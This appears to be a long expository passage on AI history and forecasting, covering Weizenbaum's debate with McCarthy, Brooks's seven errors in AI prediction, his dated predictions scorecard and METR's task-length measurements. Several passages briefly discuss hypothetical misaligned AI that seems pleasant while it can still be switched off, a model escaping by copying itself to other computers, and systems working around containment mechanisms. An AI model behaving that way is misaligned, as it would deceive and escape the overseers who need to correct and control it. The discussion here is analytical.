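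Weizenbaum also thought scientists should refuse to do certain research. He called some projects obscene, among them connecting an animal's brain to a computer and building machines to replace human respect, understanding and love. He also wanted scientists to give up work with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee. Buchanan replied that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects. He is right that the rule is far too broad if it covers all such effects, but it rules out much less if it covers only irreversible ones. People who worry about extinction now argue for something similar to this narrower rule.

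Weizenbaum's main example was speech recognition, which the Defense Department was paying for. He wrote that its sponsor saw the project as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use the results to eavesdrop on private conversations. The department's research agency had also funded the computer project on which he built ELIZA. In 1972 he had called it thoroughly immoral to excuse such work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. When Wiener turned down the company that wanted automatic factories, he had assumed that someone else would do the work and planned accordingly.

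Weizenbaum uses a story in *Computer Power and Human Reason* to criticise scientists who kept to technical arguments. According to the University of St Andrews' summary of the book, some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection was enough, so they offered the military the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

### McCarthy's objections

John McCarthy, who had founded MIT's AI group with Minsky and then moved to Stanford, circulated a hostile review of the book in March 1976. Weizenbaum answered in April, and two days later McCarthy challenged him to a public debate. Both men were rude. McCarthy linked the book to the New Left and to a struggle over academic appointments at MIT, and Weizenbaum (1976) called such tactics indecent in *A Response to John McCarthy*.

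McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, denied that a computer's different experience would prevent it from understanding people, since people who are deaf, mute and blind can develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. Their example shows that understanding does not depend on sight or hearing, but it is weaker evidence about computers, because deaf-blind people still have parents, get hungry and feel pain. Weizenbaum had set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He claimed only that its intelligence would always be "alien" to ours in a certain range of human affairs, because it could not learn about the world as a human being does.

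McCarthy and Weizenbaum also disagreed about therapy. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that a lobotomy "cures" some disorders too. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object, as he thought many surgeons eventually saw everyone, including themselves. McCarthy answered that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it isn't a cure. This is the better use of the word, but it leaves open whether a program would have cured its patients if it relieved their depression but left them thinking of themselves as faulty equipment. McCarthy said he had no therapy program to defend, and thought people should understand the mind better before working on one.

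McCarthy's most powerful objection was to the word "obscene". He argued that when a well-known professor calls a colleague's research obscene, other people start to ask how they can stop it, and he said that some already had proposals. He asked for a definition that a poor graduate student could use to be sure of staying innocent. Weizenbaum never supplied one. He said he wasn't asking others to adopt his criteria, only to have the courage to refuse when an inner voice told them an act was wrong. Buchanan remarked that people don't feel safer because a stranger has consulted his conscience.

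Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) argued that refusing to do such research can also do harm. He believed that research for the American missile defence programme made nuclear war less likely, so Weizenbaum made war more likely whenever he persuaded a scientist to stay away. He also thought that people who trusted a program too much would discover their mistake through a rude shock, and mentioned the seals on solid rocket boosters. Four months earlier, the failure of one of those seals had destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* and killed seven people. Everyone saw the shuttle explode, but if a program refuses parole to the wrong prisoners, people may never notice.

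Minsky seems to have published no reply to the book. But Benjamin Kuipers, of MIT's AI laboratory, attended a short seminar with Weizenbaum and then wrote *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976) to set out the good points that he thought Weizenbaum had made badly. Kuipers accepted that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from any intelligent computer, and that a computer would therefore make an unsuitable judge or psychiatrist, but he considered this a technical judgement rather than a moral one. He also insisted that a human being is responsible for anything a machine does.

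Weizenbaum worried that programmers with no theory of the mind would build intelligent programs, and that these programs would teach people nothing about themselves. Kuipers thought it exceedingly unlikely that anyone could solve such hard problems without a deep theory. He was too confident, since today's language models came from training on huge amounts of text, and researchers still have no deep theory of how they work.

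### If the machines could understand

If a parole program understood prisoners as well as the wisest judge, Buchanan's version of the argument would fail, because its second premise would be false. The program might still be alien, but that objection is weaker than it was in 1976, because language models have learned from an immense record of what people have written about their lives. They may miss what words cannot express, but a judge also knows most prisoners mainly through documents and testimony. Weizenbaum (1967) had argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that absolute understanding is impossible for both people and machines, and that how much is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. By that standard, a machine might one day understand enough for a parole hearing.

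Weizenbaum's fear for patients is a prediction about people, and it could come true however capable the program is. Researchers could test it by comparing how patients of human and machine therapists come to see themselves. If they found no difference, the objection would fail even if the program understood nothing.

The argument about responsibility applies even if the program is brilliant, because an official who signs whatever it recommends has still stopped judging, and the prisoner still has nobody to argue with. Buchanan's partial remedy was to build programs that can explain their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, and to give them to managers who are able and willing to overrule them. Weizenbaum's praise of DENDRAL suggests that he would have accepted this for chemistry. Tegmark's proposal to have neural networks write programs that come with proofs addresses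 the same complaint. But in a parole case, someone must still decide how much risk to accept, however well the program explains its reasoning.

Weizenbaum's objection to military and police uses grows stronger as the machines improve, since a more accurate speech recogniser is a better tool for spying. But he misjudged who would use speech recognition when he suggested in 1972 that it would serve mainly to spy on private communications. Vast numbers of people have since used it to dictate messages, and deaf people read the captions it produces. If everyone had followed his advice, it would have prevented these uses as well as the surveillance.

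The historian Sarasin (2022) reread the book and found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory. One apparent contradiction is only an unfamiliar combination of views. Weizenbaum doubted that machines would ever understand people, and he thought most of the harm computers could do came from abilities people wrongly attributed to them. Sceptics such as Brooks, who warns against mistaking a machine's performance for competence, could agree with all of that. But Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to renounce whole areas of work, which is closer to the position of the campaigners who now call for a ban on superintelligence. They mostly want governments to impose the ban, while he appealed to each scientist's conscience. Proof that a machine was safe and under control would also remove their main objection, but he would still have opposed letting it decide who gets parole.

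## Brooks's seven errors in predicting AI

Rodney Brooks shares Weizenbaum's worry that people credit machines with abilities they lack, and he has spent much of his later career explaining how they make that mistake. Unlike Weizenbaum, he wants intelligent machines to exist, and decades of trying to build them left him with a strong sense of how hard it is.

### Robots without a map

Brooks grew up in Australia, earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1981 and by 1990 led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, according to the biographical note in Brooks (1990). Most mobile robots of the time worked in a fixed sequence. A camera gathered data, one program turned the data into a model of the room, another planned a route through it, and the robot moved only after these steps were finished. In a busy office, the model was often out of date by then.

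In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described robots that had no such central model. He built their control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer stopped the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. If someone stepped in front of the robot, the lowest layer turned it aside without using a plan. These robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices, and one collected empty drink cans from people's desks.

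Brooks defended this approach with a timeline of evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that moving around and staying alive must be the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can do both. In a second paper, *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the design of ordinary computers had misled researchers about thought, because animal intelligence works in a completely different way.

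Brooks was right that physical skill is hard for machines, but he seems to have been wrong that they need it before they can reason. If they did, superintelligence would have to wait for very good robots. But engineers have since built language models that write essays and prove theorems without ever having had a body, while robots are still much less dependable in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### A tool, not a threat

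In November 2014 Brooks published a post called "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat" on the website of Rethink Robotics, a company he had co-founded. He wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real progress in one part of the field with progress towards a machine that has its own intentions, which is vastly harder to build. This is a reasonable reply to people who fear a machine that hates them, but it does not address Wiener's example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner without any malice.

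In July 2017, after Elon Musk had again called AI an existential threat, Brooks told TechCrunch that people who say this, such as Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, do not work in AI. He said people who work in AI know how hard it is to turn anything into a working product. But Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-authors on the 2014 article, does work in AI. Experience of building AI is more useful for judging when a powerful system might arrive than for judging whether people could control it.

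That September, Brooks (2017) set out his case in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, an essay on his website. One thing that provoked him was a news story claiming that robots would take half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years. The story seemed to say that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from 1 million to 50,000. Brooks (2017) asked how many robots were working in those jobs, and answered "ZERO". A reader pointed out that people could already buy robot lawnmowers. Brooks replied that he had owned one in about 2000, but that groundskeeping was a very different job.

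Brooks divided predictions about AI into four kinds. The first concerned AGI, by which he meant autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. He thought AGI was possible in principle, but much further away than most pundits said, and perhaps too hard for humans to work out.

The second was the Singularity, the idea that AI will become better than people at AI research and then improve itself at a runaway pace. Brooks called this "Techno religion!" He pointed out that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was a good reason for doubt in 2017, but it no longer holds, because language models now write and correct long programs. He also considered copying a brain. Researchers had known the complete wiring of a worm with 302 neurons for about thirty years, but the project to simulate it was not yet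 half finished.

The third prediction was of very capable machines that do not share human values, and the fourth was of machines that actively dislike people and decide to destroy them. Brooks called the fourth "even wronger" than the third.

Brooks argued against the third prediction by addressing a well-known example in which a machine told to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips. He said such a program could never exist, because if it were smart enough to subvert human society, it would also be smart enough to understand the problems it was causing. This is the essay's only direct argument that a dangerous superintelligence is impossible rather than far off, and it is not one of the seven errors.

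The argument is also weak, for the same reason as the similar objection to Minsky's Riemann example. A burglar understands that the householder wants to keep her jewellery but steals it anyway. Brooks would need to show that a machine that understands human wishes will also adopt them.

He suggested that this worry began with researchers who had found an interesting problem and used their "well known voices" to present it as urgent. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told TechCrunch two months earlier, since these researchers did work in AI.

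Brooks also thought it was vain to hope for a mathematical proof that an AI system shares human goals. He wrote that large teams working for years could not prove that hackers could not break into a 1,000-line program. He overstated this a little, because in 2009 an Australian team had proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. But their proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and large AI systems are far harder to analyse. Brooks and Tegmark disagree about how much such methods can prove.

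Brooks did not think people needed proofs. He said they had lived with horses for thousands of years with "not a single theorem about horses", even though horses are stronger than people and have desires of their own. But people control horses because people are cleverer, and in Tegmark's scenario the machines would be cleverer than people.

### Amara's law and imaginary magic

Brooks advised readers to check any pundit's argument for the seven errors, and said he could always find two, three or four of them. But a forecast can be right even if the person who made it reasoned badly. Finding an error removes one reason to believe the forecast, and how much that matters depends on what other reasons there are.

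The first error is overestimating what a technology will do in the short run and underestimating what it will do in the long run, a tendency known as Amara's law after the futurist Roy Amara. Brooks's example was GPS. The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 so that its military could place bombs precisely. It nearly cancelled the programme several times, first used it for bombing in the 1991 Gulf War, and did not generally trust it until the early 2000s. By 2017 GPS was helping to keep the electrical grid running and guiding which seeds farmers planted in each part of a field, uses its designers had never considered.

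Amara's law is only about timing, and its claim that people underestimate a technology's long-term effects supports those who worry about the distant future. Brooks thought people were probably underestimating AI in this way. He said they were expecting those effects much too soon, but he did not say when the long term would begin.

The second error, imagining magic, draws on Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks imagined taking Isaac Newton to the chapel of his old Cambridge college and handing him an iPhone. Newton would see it glow, play church music and display his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. He would not know how it worked, so he would not know its limits. He might expect it to run forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold.

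Brooks said he often encountered this error when he debated whether people should fear AGI. His opponents told him that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be, and he replied, "That is not an argument." He was right, because if a superintelligence can do anything, no evidence could count against a story about what it will do.

However, Newton would have underestimated the phone as well as overestimated it. Brooks also asked whether Newton would guess that it could let him talk to people anywhere in the world, and he probably wouldn't. Not knowing a technology's limits is no reason to assume that they are narrow. The objection also doesn't apply to arguments that depend on specific, limited abilities. For example, Minsky's mathematical machine needs no magical abilities, since it has to plan and to acquire computers.

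Brooks admitted that another of Clarke's laws should make him nervous: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong.

### Performance, competence and suitcase words

The third error is judging a machine's general competence from its performance on one task. This usually works with people. If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, she probably also knows how to pay on the bus. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, he can probably say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption, but they could not answer any questions and lacked basic knowledge, such as what a person is or that parks are usually outdoors.

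This argument is about timing because it tells people to discount impressive demonstrations. Brooks was right about the programs he described, but general-purpose language models can now answer all his Frisbee questions. People still make the error because the models' abilities are very uneven. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and anyone who had watched only that part would have expected better research than they produced. The papers' original authors rejected both of the results that Kirgis and colleagues examined.

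Brooks's argument applies to failures as well as successes. He described a hardware store employee who sends a customer looking for an electrical fitting to the garden tools. The customer sensibly concludes that the employee does not know the shop and asks someone else next time. Judging an AI system by one such failure would be as unreliable as judging it by one success. A model that makes a silly arithmetic mistake may still be very good at breaking into computers. A machine also does not need a person's all-round competence to be dangerous, since Wiener's missile program only had to be good at war games.

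The fourth error on Brooks's list concerns what Minsky called suitcase words, which carry many meanings. "Learning" is one, because learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning the tune of a song. When people read that a machine has learned something, they picture a person learning it. Brooks wrote in 2017 that engineers had to prepare special data and a custom learning structure for every new kind of problem. He listed 22 verbs that researchers had applied to machines in some narrow sense, including "imagine", "intend", "plan" and "understand".

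He also thought it misleading to say that AlphaGo had "played" Go when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The program had no concept of a game, and a small change in the rules would have defeated it. Unlike Lee, it also had the support of a large group of computers and a team of more than 100 scientists.

Warnings about suitcase words are useful against headlines and against anyone who argues that a machine will want power because a newspaper said it "wants" to win. They do little against the better arguments for existential risk, because a machine that orders a missile launch is just as dangerous whether or not it really "plans" the attack. Brooks's point about custom engineering has also lost most of its force, since the same language model can translate a letter, explain a contract and write a program.

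### Exponentials

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Moore's law is the most famous example in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. He was right, as Denning (2017) noted, and the number kept doubling for decades, though more slowly. Brooks thought this long success had persuaded people that all technology works this way. He gave three reasons why apparently exponential growth might stop: it may reach a physical limit, customers may stop wanting more, or it may never have been exponential.

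Brooks's example of customers losing interest was the iPod, Apple's portable music player. When he ran CSAIL and was raising money for more than 90 research groups, he used to show sponsors how much music storage people could buy for about $400, and the figures doubled perfectly. A month after his essay appeared, MIT Technology Review printed a shorter version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, with the same amounts of storage but different years.

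| Storage in gigabytes | Year in Brooks's blog | Year in MIT Technology Review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2003 | 2002 |
| 20 | 2004 | 2003 |
| 40 | 2005 | 2004 |
| 80 | 2006 | 2006 |
| 160 | 2007 | 2007 |

The blog's dates imply that storage doubled every year. Ten more doublings after 2007 would multiply 160 gigabytes by 1,024, so a $400 iPod in 2017 should have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The largest iPhone that year held 256 gigabytes and cost more, so the forecast was 640 times too high. The magazine's dates imply only four doublings in five years. Continuing at that rate would have meant eight more doublings by 2017 and a forecast of about 41,000 gigabytes, although the magazine kept the figure of 160,000. The lower forecast would still have been 160 times too high. Few people wanted to pay for more space once an iPod could hold all their music.

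Brooks had once taken this extrapolation seriously. In MIT Technology Review's *The Other Exponentials* (2004), he calculated that if storage kept doubling every year, people would carry 20 million gigabytes in their pockets in 20 years. He thought a teenager would probably be able to carry every film ever made on a $400 iPod. He also calculated there that, at the rate costs were then falling, sequencing a person's genome would cost $32,000 by 2020. The actual cost by then was under $1,000. Storage growth fell far short of his extrapolation while sequencing costs fell much faster than his, so a general suspicion of exponentials would not have told him which to believe.

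People who worry about superintelligence also know that exponential trends can break down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a survey of such breakdowns, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. For about 20 years, manufacturers of one common kind of memory chip quadrupled its capacity every three years. From 2006 to 2010, they doubled it only once.

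For AI, Brooks relied mainly on his third reason. Moore's law worked because engineers could keep halving the amount of material that stored a yes or a no, until they ran into quantum effects. He saw no comparable process driving AI. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, had taken thirty years to succeed, and he called its success "an isolated event". Others might follow, but no law governed how often.

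The best evidence against Brooks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, and then finds the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a sixtyfold increase. The length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%.

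METR's latest usable measurement, from May 2026, was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and it described figures it published in June as not robust. Nobody can tell from these tests whether the trend has since slowed or sped up. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs, and software tasks with a clear right answer are easier to score than much of what people do at work.

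Seven years of fairly steady improvement is hard to explain as an isolated event. Brooks could reply that nobody has found a mechanism that guarantees the next doubling, and that a shortage of money, chips or electricity might prevent it. That's true, but his iPod forecast became absurd only after ten more doublings. Three or four more would take AI from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about a month.

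Forecasters can also predict AI progress without extending a curve. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) contrasted extrapolation with reasoning from first principles, for example about how much computing the human brain does and how much training data exists for a task. Brooks's warning about exponentials does not apply to first-principles forecasts, though they have other weaknesses. Brooks's own expectation that AGI is far away also rests partly on extrapolation, since he pointed out that researchers had been stuck on the same problems of common sense for at least fifty years.

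### Hollywood scenarios

In many science fiction films, the world is the same as today's except for one new invention. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a woman.

Brooks thought that many AI researchers imagine superintelligence suddenly arriving in today's world. He expected it to develop gradually. Arrogant and unpleasant machines would come first, followed by quite annoying ones, then "really grumpy machines", and then machines still less intelligent and less belligerent than an evil superintelligence. People would gain experience with each kind and change both the machines and the world around them. He accepted that there might be challenges, but thought they would be less sudden than many people think.

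This is probably his most important argument about existential risk, because it would apply even if superintelligence were close. The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 give it some support, since they served as warnings and involved systems that were far from able to take over the world.

But Brooks assumed that the weaker machines would fail in ways that resemble the failures of the stronger ones, and that people would have enough time to learn from these warnings before the stronger machines arrived. A warning can come too late, as it does for Wiener's driver when he sees the wall. A machine that dislikes people might be grumpy at first, but a misaligned machine with an ordinary goal has no reason to be, and it might be pleasant and useful for as long as people could still switch it off.

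People would then have to act on what they learned. One of Brooks's readers objected that someone could use similar arguments to dismiss global warming. Brooks answered that there had long been data on global warming, but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines are possible. He had a fair point about the data, but he also told another reader that he liked to think of himself as a thinking machine, which is evidence that machines can at least think. Climate change is still a problem for his argument, because scientists gave decades of warning and emissions kept rising. Burning fuel was profitable, and no country wanted to stop alone. Companies and governments competing to build AI have similar reasons to continue.

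### Slow deployment

The last error is to expect new technology to spread quickly. A company like Facebook can change its software almost every hour, because copying code costs almost nothing. Hardware is expensive, so people keep it. Brooks pointed out that the US Air Force still flew a 1961 version of the B-52 bomber and planned to keep it until at least 2040. He had seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, which came out in 1990, and even new factories used control systems based on a design from 1968. A major manufacturer of this equipment told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

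Self-driving cars had also been slow to come into wide use. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team had a van drive itself along a public motorway for 20 kilometres at 90 kilometres per hour. Thirty years later nobody had deployed self-driving cars on a large scale, and Brooks thought that might take four, five or six decades from that first drive.

He used these examples to argue that the paper-clip machine could not simply take over the world's factories, because there would be "people in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come". This is a good objection to any scenario in which a superintelligence needs factories soon after it arrives. It is also a reason to expect machines to replace workers more slowly than the news story claimed.

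Brooks's argument about slow deployment is less persuasive about loss of control in general. An AI model is software, so it belongs on the fast side of his comparison. A company can give a new model to millions of people in a day, and a model that escaped could copy itself to other computers without anyone having to install new equipment. Old equipment would not necessarily stop it from doing harm either. A missile launch system that runs on floppy disks, as the American one did in 2017, is hard to reach from the internet, but many power stations and hospitals have connected their old machines to modern networks, where people can already attack them.

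## Brooks's dated predictions and how they have fared

Less than four months after publishing his list of errors, Brooks (2018) published *My Dated Predictions*. He wrote that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration, and he put dates on his own expectations, which let readers check them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) explained that he had wanted to answer the hype about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which had led some people to fear that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs and others to hope for a safe haven on Mars.

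Brooks dates his predictions with three labels, which he restates in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). "BY 2027" means that something will happen by 2027, and "NET 2032" means that it will happen no earlier than 2032. "NIML", or "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, when he will have just turned 95. Every 1 January he marks the predictions whose dates have come up as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, without changing their original wording. He has promised to continue until 2050.

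A "BY" prediction fails if the event hasn't happened by the given date, while a "NET" (no earlier than) prediction fails only if the event happens before its date. "NET 2032" will therefore be right if the event happens in 2033, in 2090 or never.

The table gives eight of his predictions about taxis, robots and AI, with his own verdicts up to July 2026.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict |
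|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area | NET 2032 | Waymo appears to offer this, but people help the cars remotely |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Right: Waymo had 5 cities in 2025 and plans 10 for 2026 |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: large language models, in 2023 |
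| A conversational agent that carries long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic: the memory is missing |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demo NET 2026, products NET 2030 and 2035 | No lab demo yet |
| A robot that takes a package from the vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Right: no plausible demo yet |
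| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Right: no robot does even one of them reliably |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or that understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. He also keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives made in 2017. The target dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his count none of those has come true.

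### The driverless taxi

Both that count and his most doubtful verdict depend on what "driverless" means. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks took two dozen rides in them in 2025. He admits that the service looks and feels like the one he said would not exist before 2032, and that it arrived eight years early.

But he does not mark the prediction as simply wrong. In January 2025 he introduced a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for cases where companies seem to have delivered something early but it is not what they promised. Waymo's remote staff can tell a confused car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

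Brooks saw how much this help matters on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm it was safe to go. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections.

This is a good argument about cost, because paying support staff reduces the savings from removing the driver. Brooks also complains, fairly, that the car often chooses its own drop-off point, so the locations are not arbitrary. His claim that remote help disqualifies the service as driverless is less persuasive. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, allows a remote assistant to advise a driverless car as long as the assistant does not drive it. By that standard, Waymo's cars are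 driverless and his date was about eight years too late.

Brooks (2026) has since accepted a looser test himself, though only for a different prediction. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* counts services with remote helpers towards the 50 cities. That prediction looks likely to hold anyway, since Waymo would have to expand from 10 cities to 50 during 2027 to prove it wrong. But if remote helpers are acceptable in 50 cities, they should be acceptable in one, and then his prediction for 2032 holds only because of the complaint about drop-off points.

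### Language models, Bitcoin and a rocket

Brooks answers "No and yes" to whether he saw large language models coming. He had written that the next big thing would appear between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published papers about it. ChatGPT became a sensation in 2023, and Google researchers had published the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, in June 2017. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the new thing would be. At the start of 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for a month, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

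A strict marker might not give Brooks even the "yes", because he predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and language models are deep neural networks. He also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Whatever the press wrote, the era continued. He had expected researchers to run into the limits of deep learning and move on, but they built much larger networks instead. This mistake is bigger than his scores suggest, and it concerns the technology that people now worry about.

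Brooks may have judged one of his predictions too harshly. He says conversational agents still lack long-term context because a language model can use only the text it is given. But since 2025 OpenAI has let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Brooks wants something closer to a person's memory of events, which is a higher standard than his 2018 prediction set.

Brooks says he almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, because its price of around $13,000 on the last day of 2017 seemed insane to him. He left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject. Bitcoin has never come close to $200 since.

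Brooks lists SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as his surprise. SpaceX launched it 46 times in the eight years before his predictions and more than 500 times in the eight years after them. He calls this a very high sustained rate of growth for any complex technology, and it is awkward for his general view because a rocket is so unlike software. He also mentions a faster case, the V-2 missile, which Germany first used in September 1944. Germany fired 3,172 of them in the last eight months of the war, over five times the number of Falcon 9 launches in sixteen years.

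### New predictions and a shorter list

In March 2025 Brooks made five more predictions, for the period up to 1 January 2036, and collected them in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*:

- Successful quantum computers will imitate particular physical systems directly, and will matter mostly for materials and physics.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and their profits will depend on how often people have to intervene.
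- The hands of humanoid robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones, and walking humanoids will be unsafe to stand near unless someone invents new mechanical systems.
- Researchers will find several candidates to replace the very simple model of a neuron, dating from 1960, on which today's networks are based, but no clear winner.
- Useful language models will be able to explain which data led to which outputs. Companies will compete over mechanisms to keep the models boxed in, most of which nobody has invented yet.

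These will be harder to judge than the 2018 predictions, since Brooks has not defined "pathetic" or said what would make a winner clear. The last prediction is the closest he comes to AI safety. His examples are of models that make things up. When he asked ChatGPT how to adapt a program to Apple's new chips, it gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist. He thinks constraining the models will fix this, but more training may not. People who fear loss of control also want such mechanisms, but theirs would have to hold against a system trying to get around them.

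In July 2026 Brooks dropped the long tables from his annual reviews, which will now discuss progress in general and mention a prediction from 2018 only when its date arrives. He also judged seven of the 2018 predictions early, all with dates from 2026 to 2028. That left 19 open, including five dated "not in my lifetime". Six of the seven were "no earlier than" predictions, and he counted all six as right. The seventh was a "by" prediction, that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, and he had been too optimistic.

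### Chatbots and humanoid robots

In his May 2025 essay *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks argued that people overestimate both technologies for much the same reason, which is that they seem human. A person who talks fluently can usually reason and knows many facts, so people assume that a fluent program could do any office job. A robot with arms and legs looks as if it could do any manual job. Investors then see an endless supply of cheap labour, white-collar from chatbots and blue-collar from robots.

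Brooks traced each kind of hype to two of the seven errors on his list. With chatbots, people confuse performance with competence, and they treat as magic a technology whose limits they don't know. With humanoids, they expect exponential improvement and rapid deployment. He argues that robots will not follow the path of computer chips. Engineers could halve the current in a chip about 22 times and it would still work, but a robot that lifts suitcases needs enough strength to do so, which limits how small it can be. Brooks guesses that today's robots might be four times bigger than necessary, which would allow at most a fourfold fall in price.

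Brooks's argument about chatbots is weaker. He says that language models can only predict likely next words and cannot reason. But next-word prediction is the task engineers trained them on, and knowing the task doesn't show what they had to learn to do it well. Being able to work out what logically follows, for example, helps a great deal in predicting the next line of a correct proof. METR's software tests are better evidence of what models can do than the training method is, and models have been completing longer and longer tasks in them.

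He also made a passing remark that matters more for existential risk. He wrote that engineers used to design machines, but that building AI by training it on huge amounts of data is like "buying a random horse and training it" in the hope that it will behave. In 2017 he had used horses to reassure people that they could live with powerful creatures they did not fully understand. Here he used a horse to illustrate the drawbacks of that lack of understanding, which is close to Tegmark's complaint about neural networks.

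### Why watching is not enough

Tesla and the robot maker Figure plan to teach humanoids to use their hands with videos of people doing chores. Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that this will fail because the videos leave out touch.

Supporters of the plan point out that learning from masses of data has already worked for speech, images and text. Brooks replied that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems start from sound that engineers have divided into frequency bands, using methods that developed from telephone technology. Image systems look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, a design based on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text split into words and pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000. People had spent a century or more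 learning to record and transmit sound and pictures, and far longer working with writing, but nobody has a comparable way to record a touch and play it back.

Human hands depend on touch far more than people notice. A hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After he numbed her fingertips, she could still see the matches and move her fingers, but she fumbled, dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

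The experiment shows that a person who learned a skill with touch struggles without it, but a machine that never had touch might learn another way. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that sceptics used to say similarly that no program could master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks says in the essay that language models did without that experience and that their success was "head spinning" for most researchers, including him. The same reader also gave the best answer to the objection, noting that language models learned from an internet full of text and that no such store of data exists for hands.

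Brooks's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. When another reader suggested other kinds of sensor, he answered that he had nothing against them and was saying only that ordinary video would not be enough. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group has built a device that mounts a robot hand alongside a person's own. The person moves the robot's fingers by moving theirs and feels some of the forces on its joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. If such methods make robots dexterous, that would not prove him wrong about video.

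Brooks also worries about safety. A humanoid keeps its balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and if it falls, the legs can hit someone very hard. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so a child-sized robot that seems harmless doesn't show that a full-sized one is safe. He advises people to stay three metres away.

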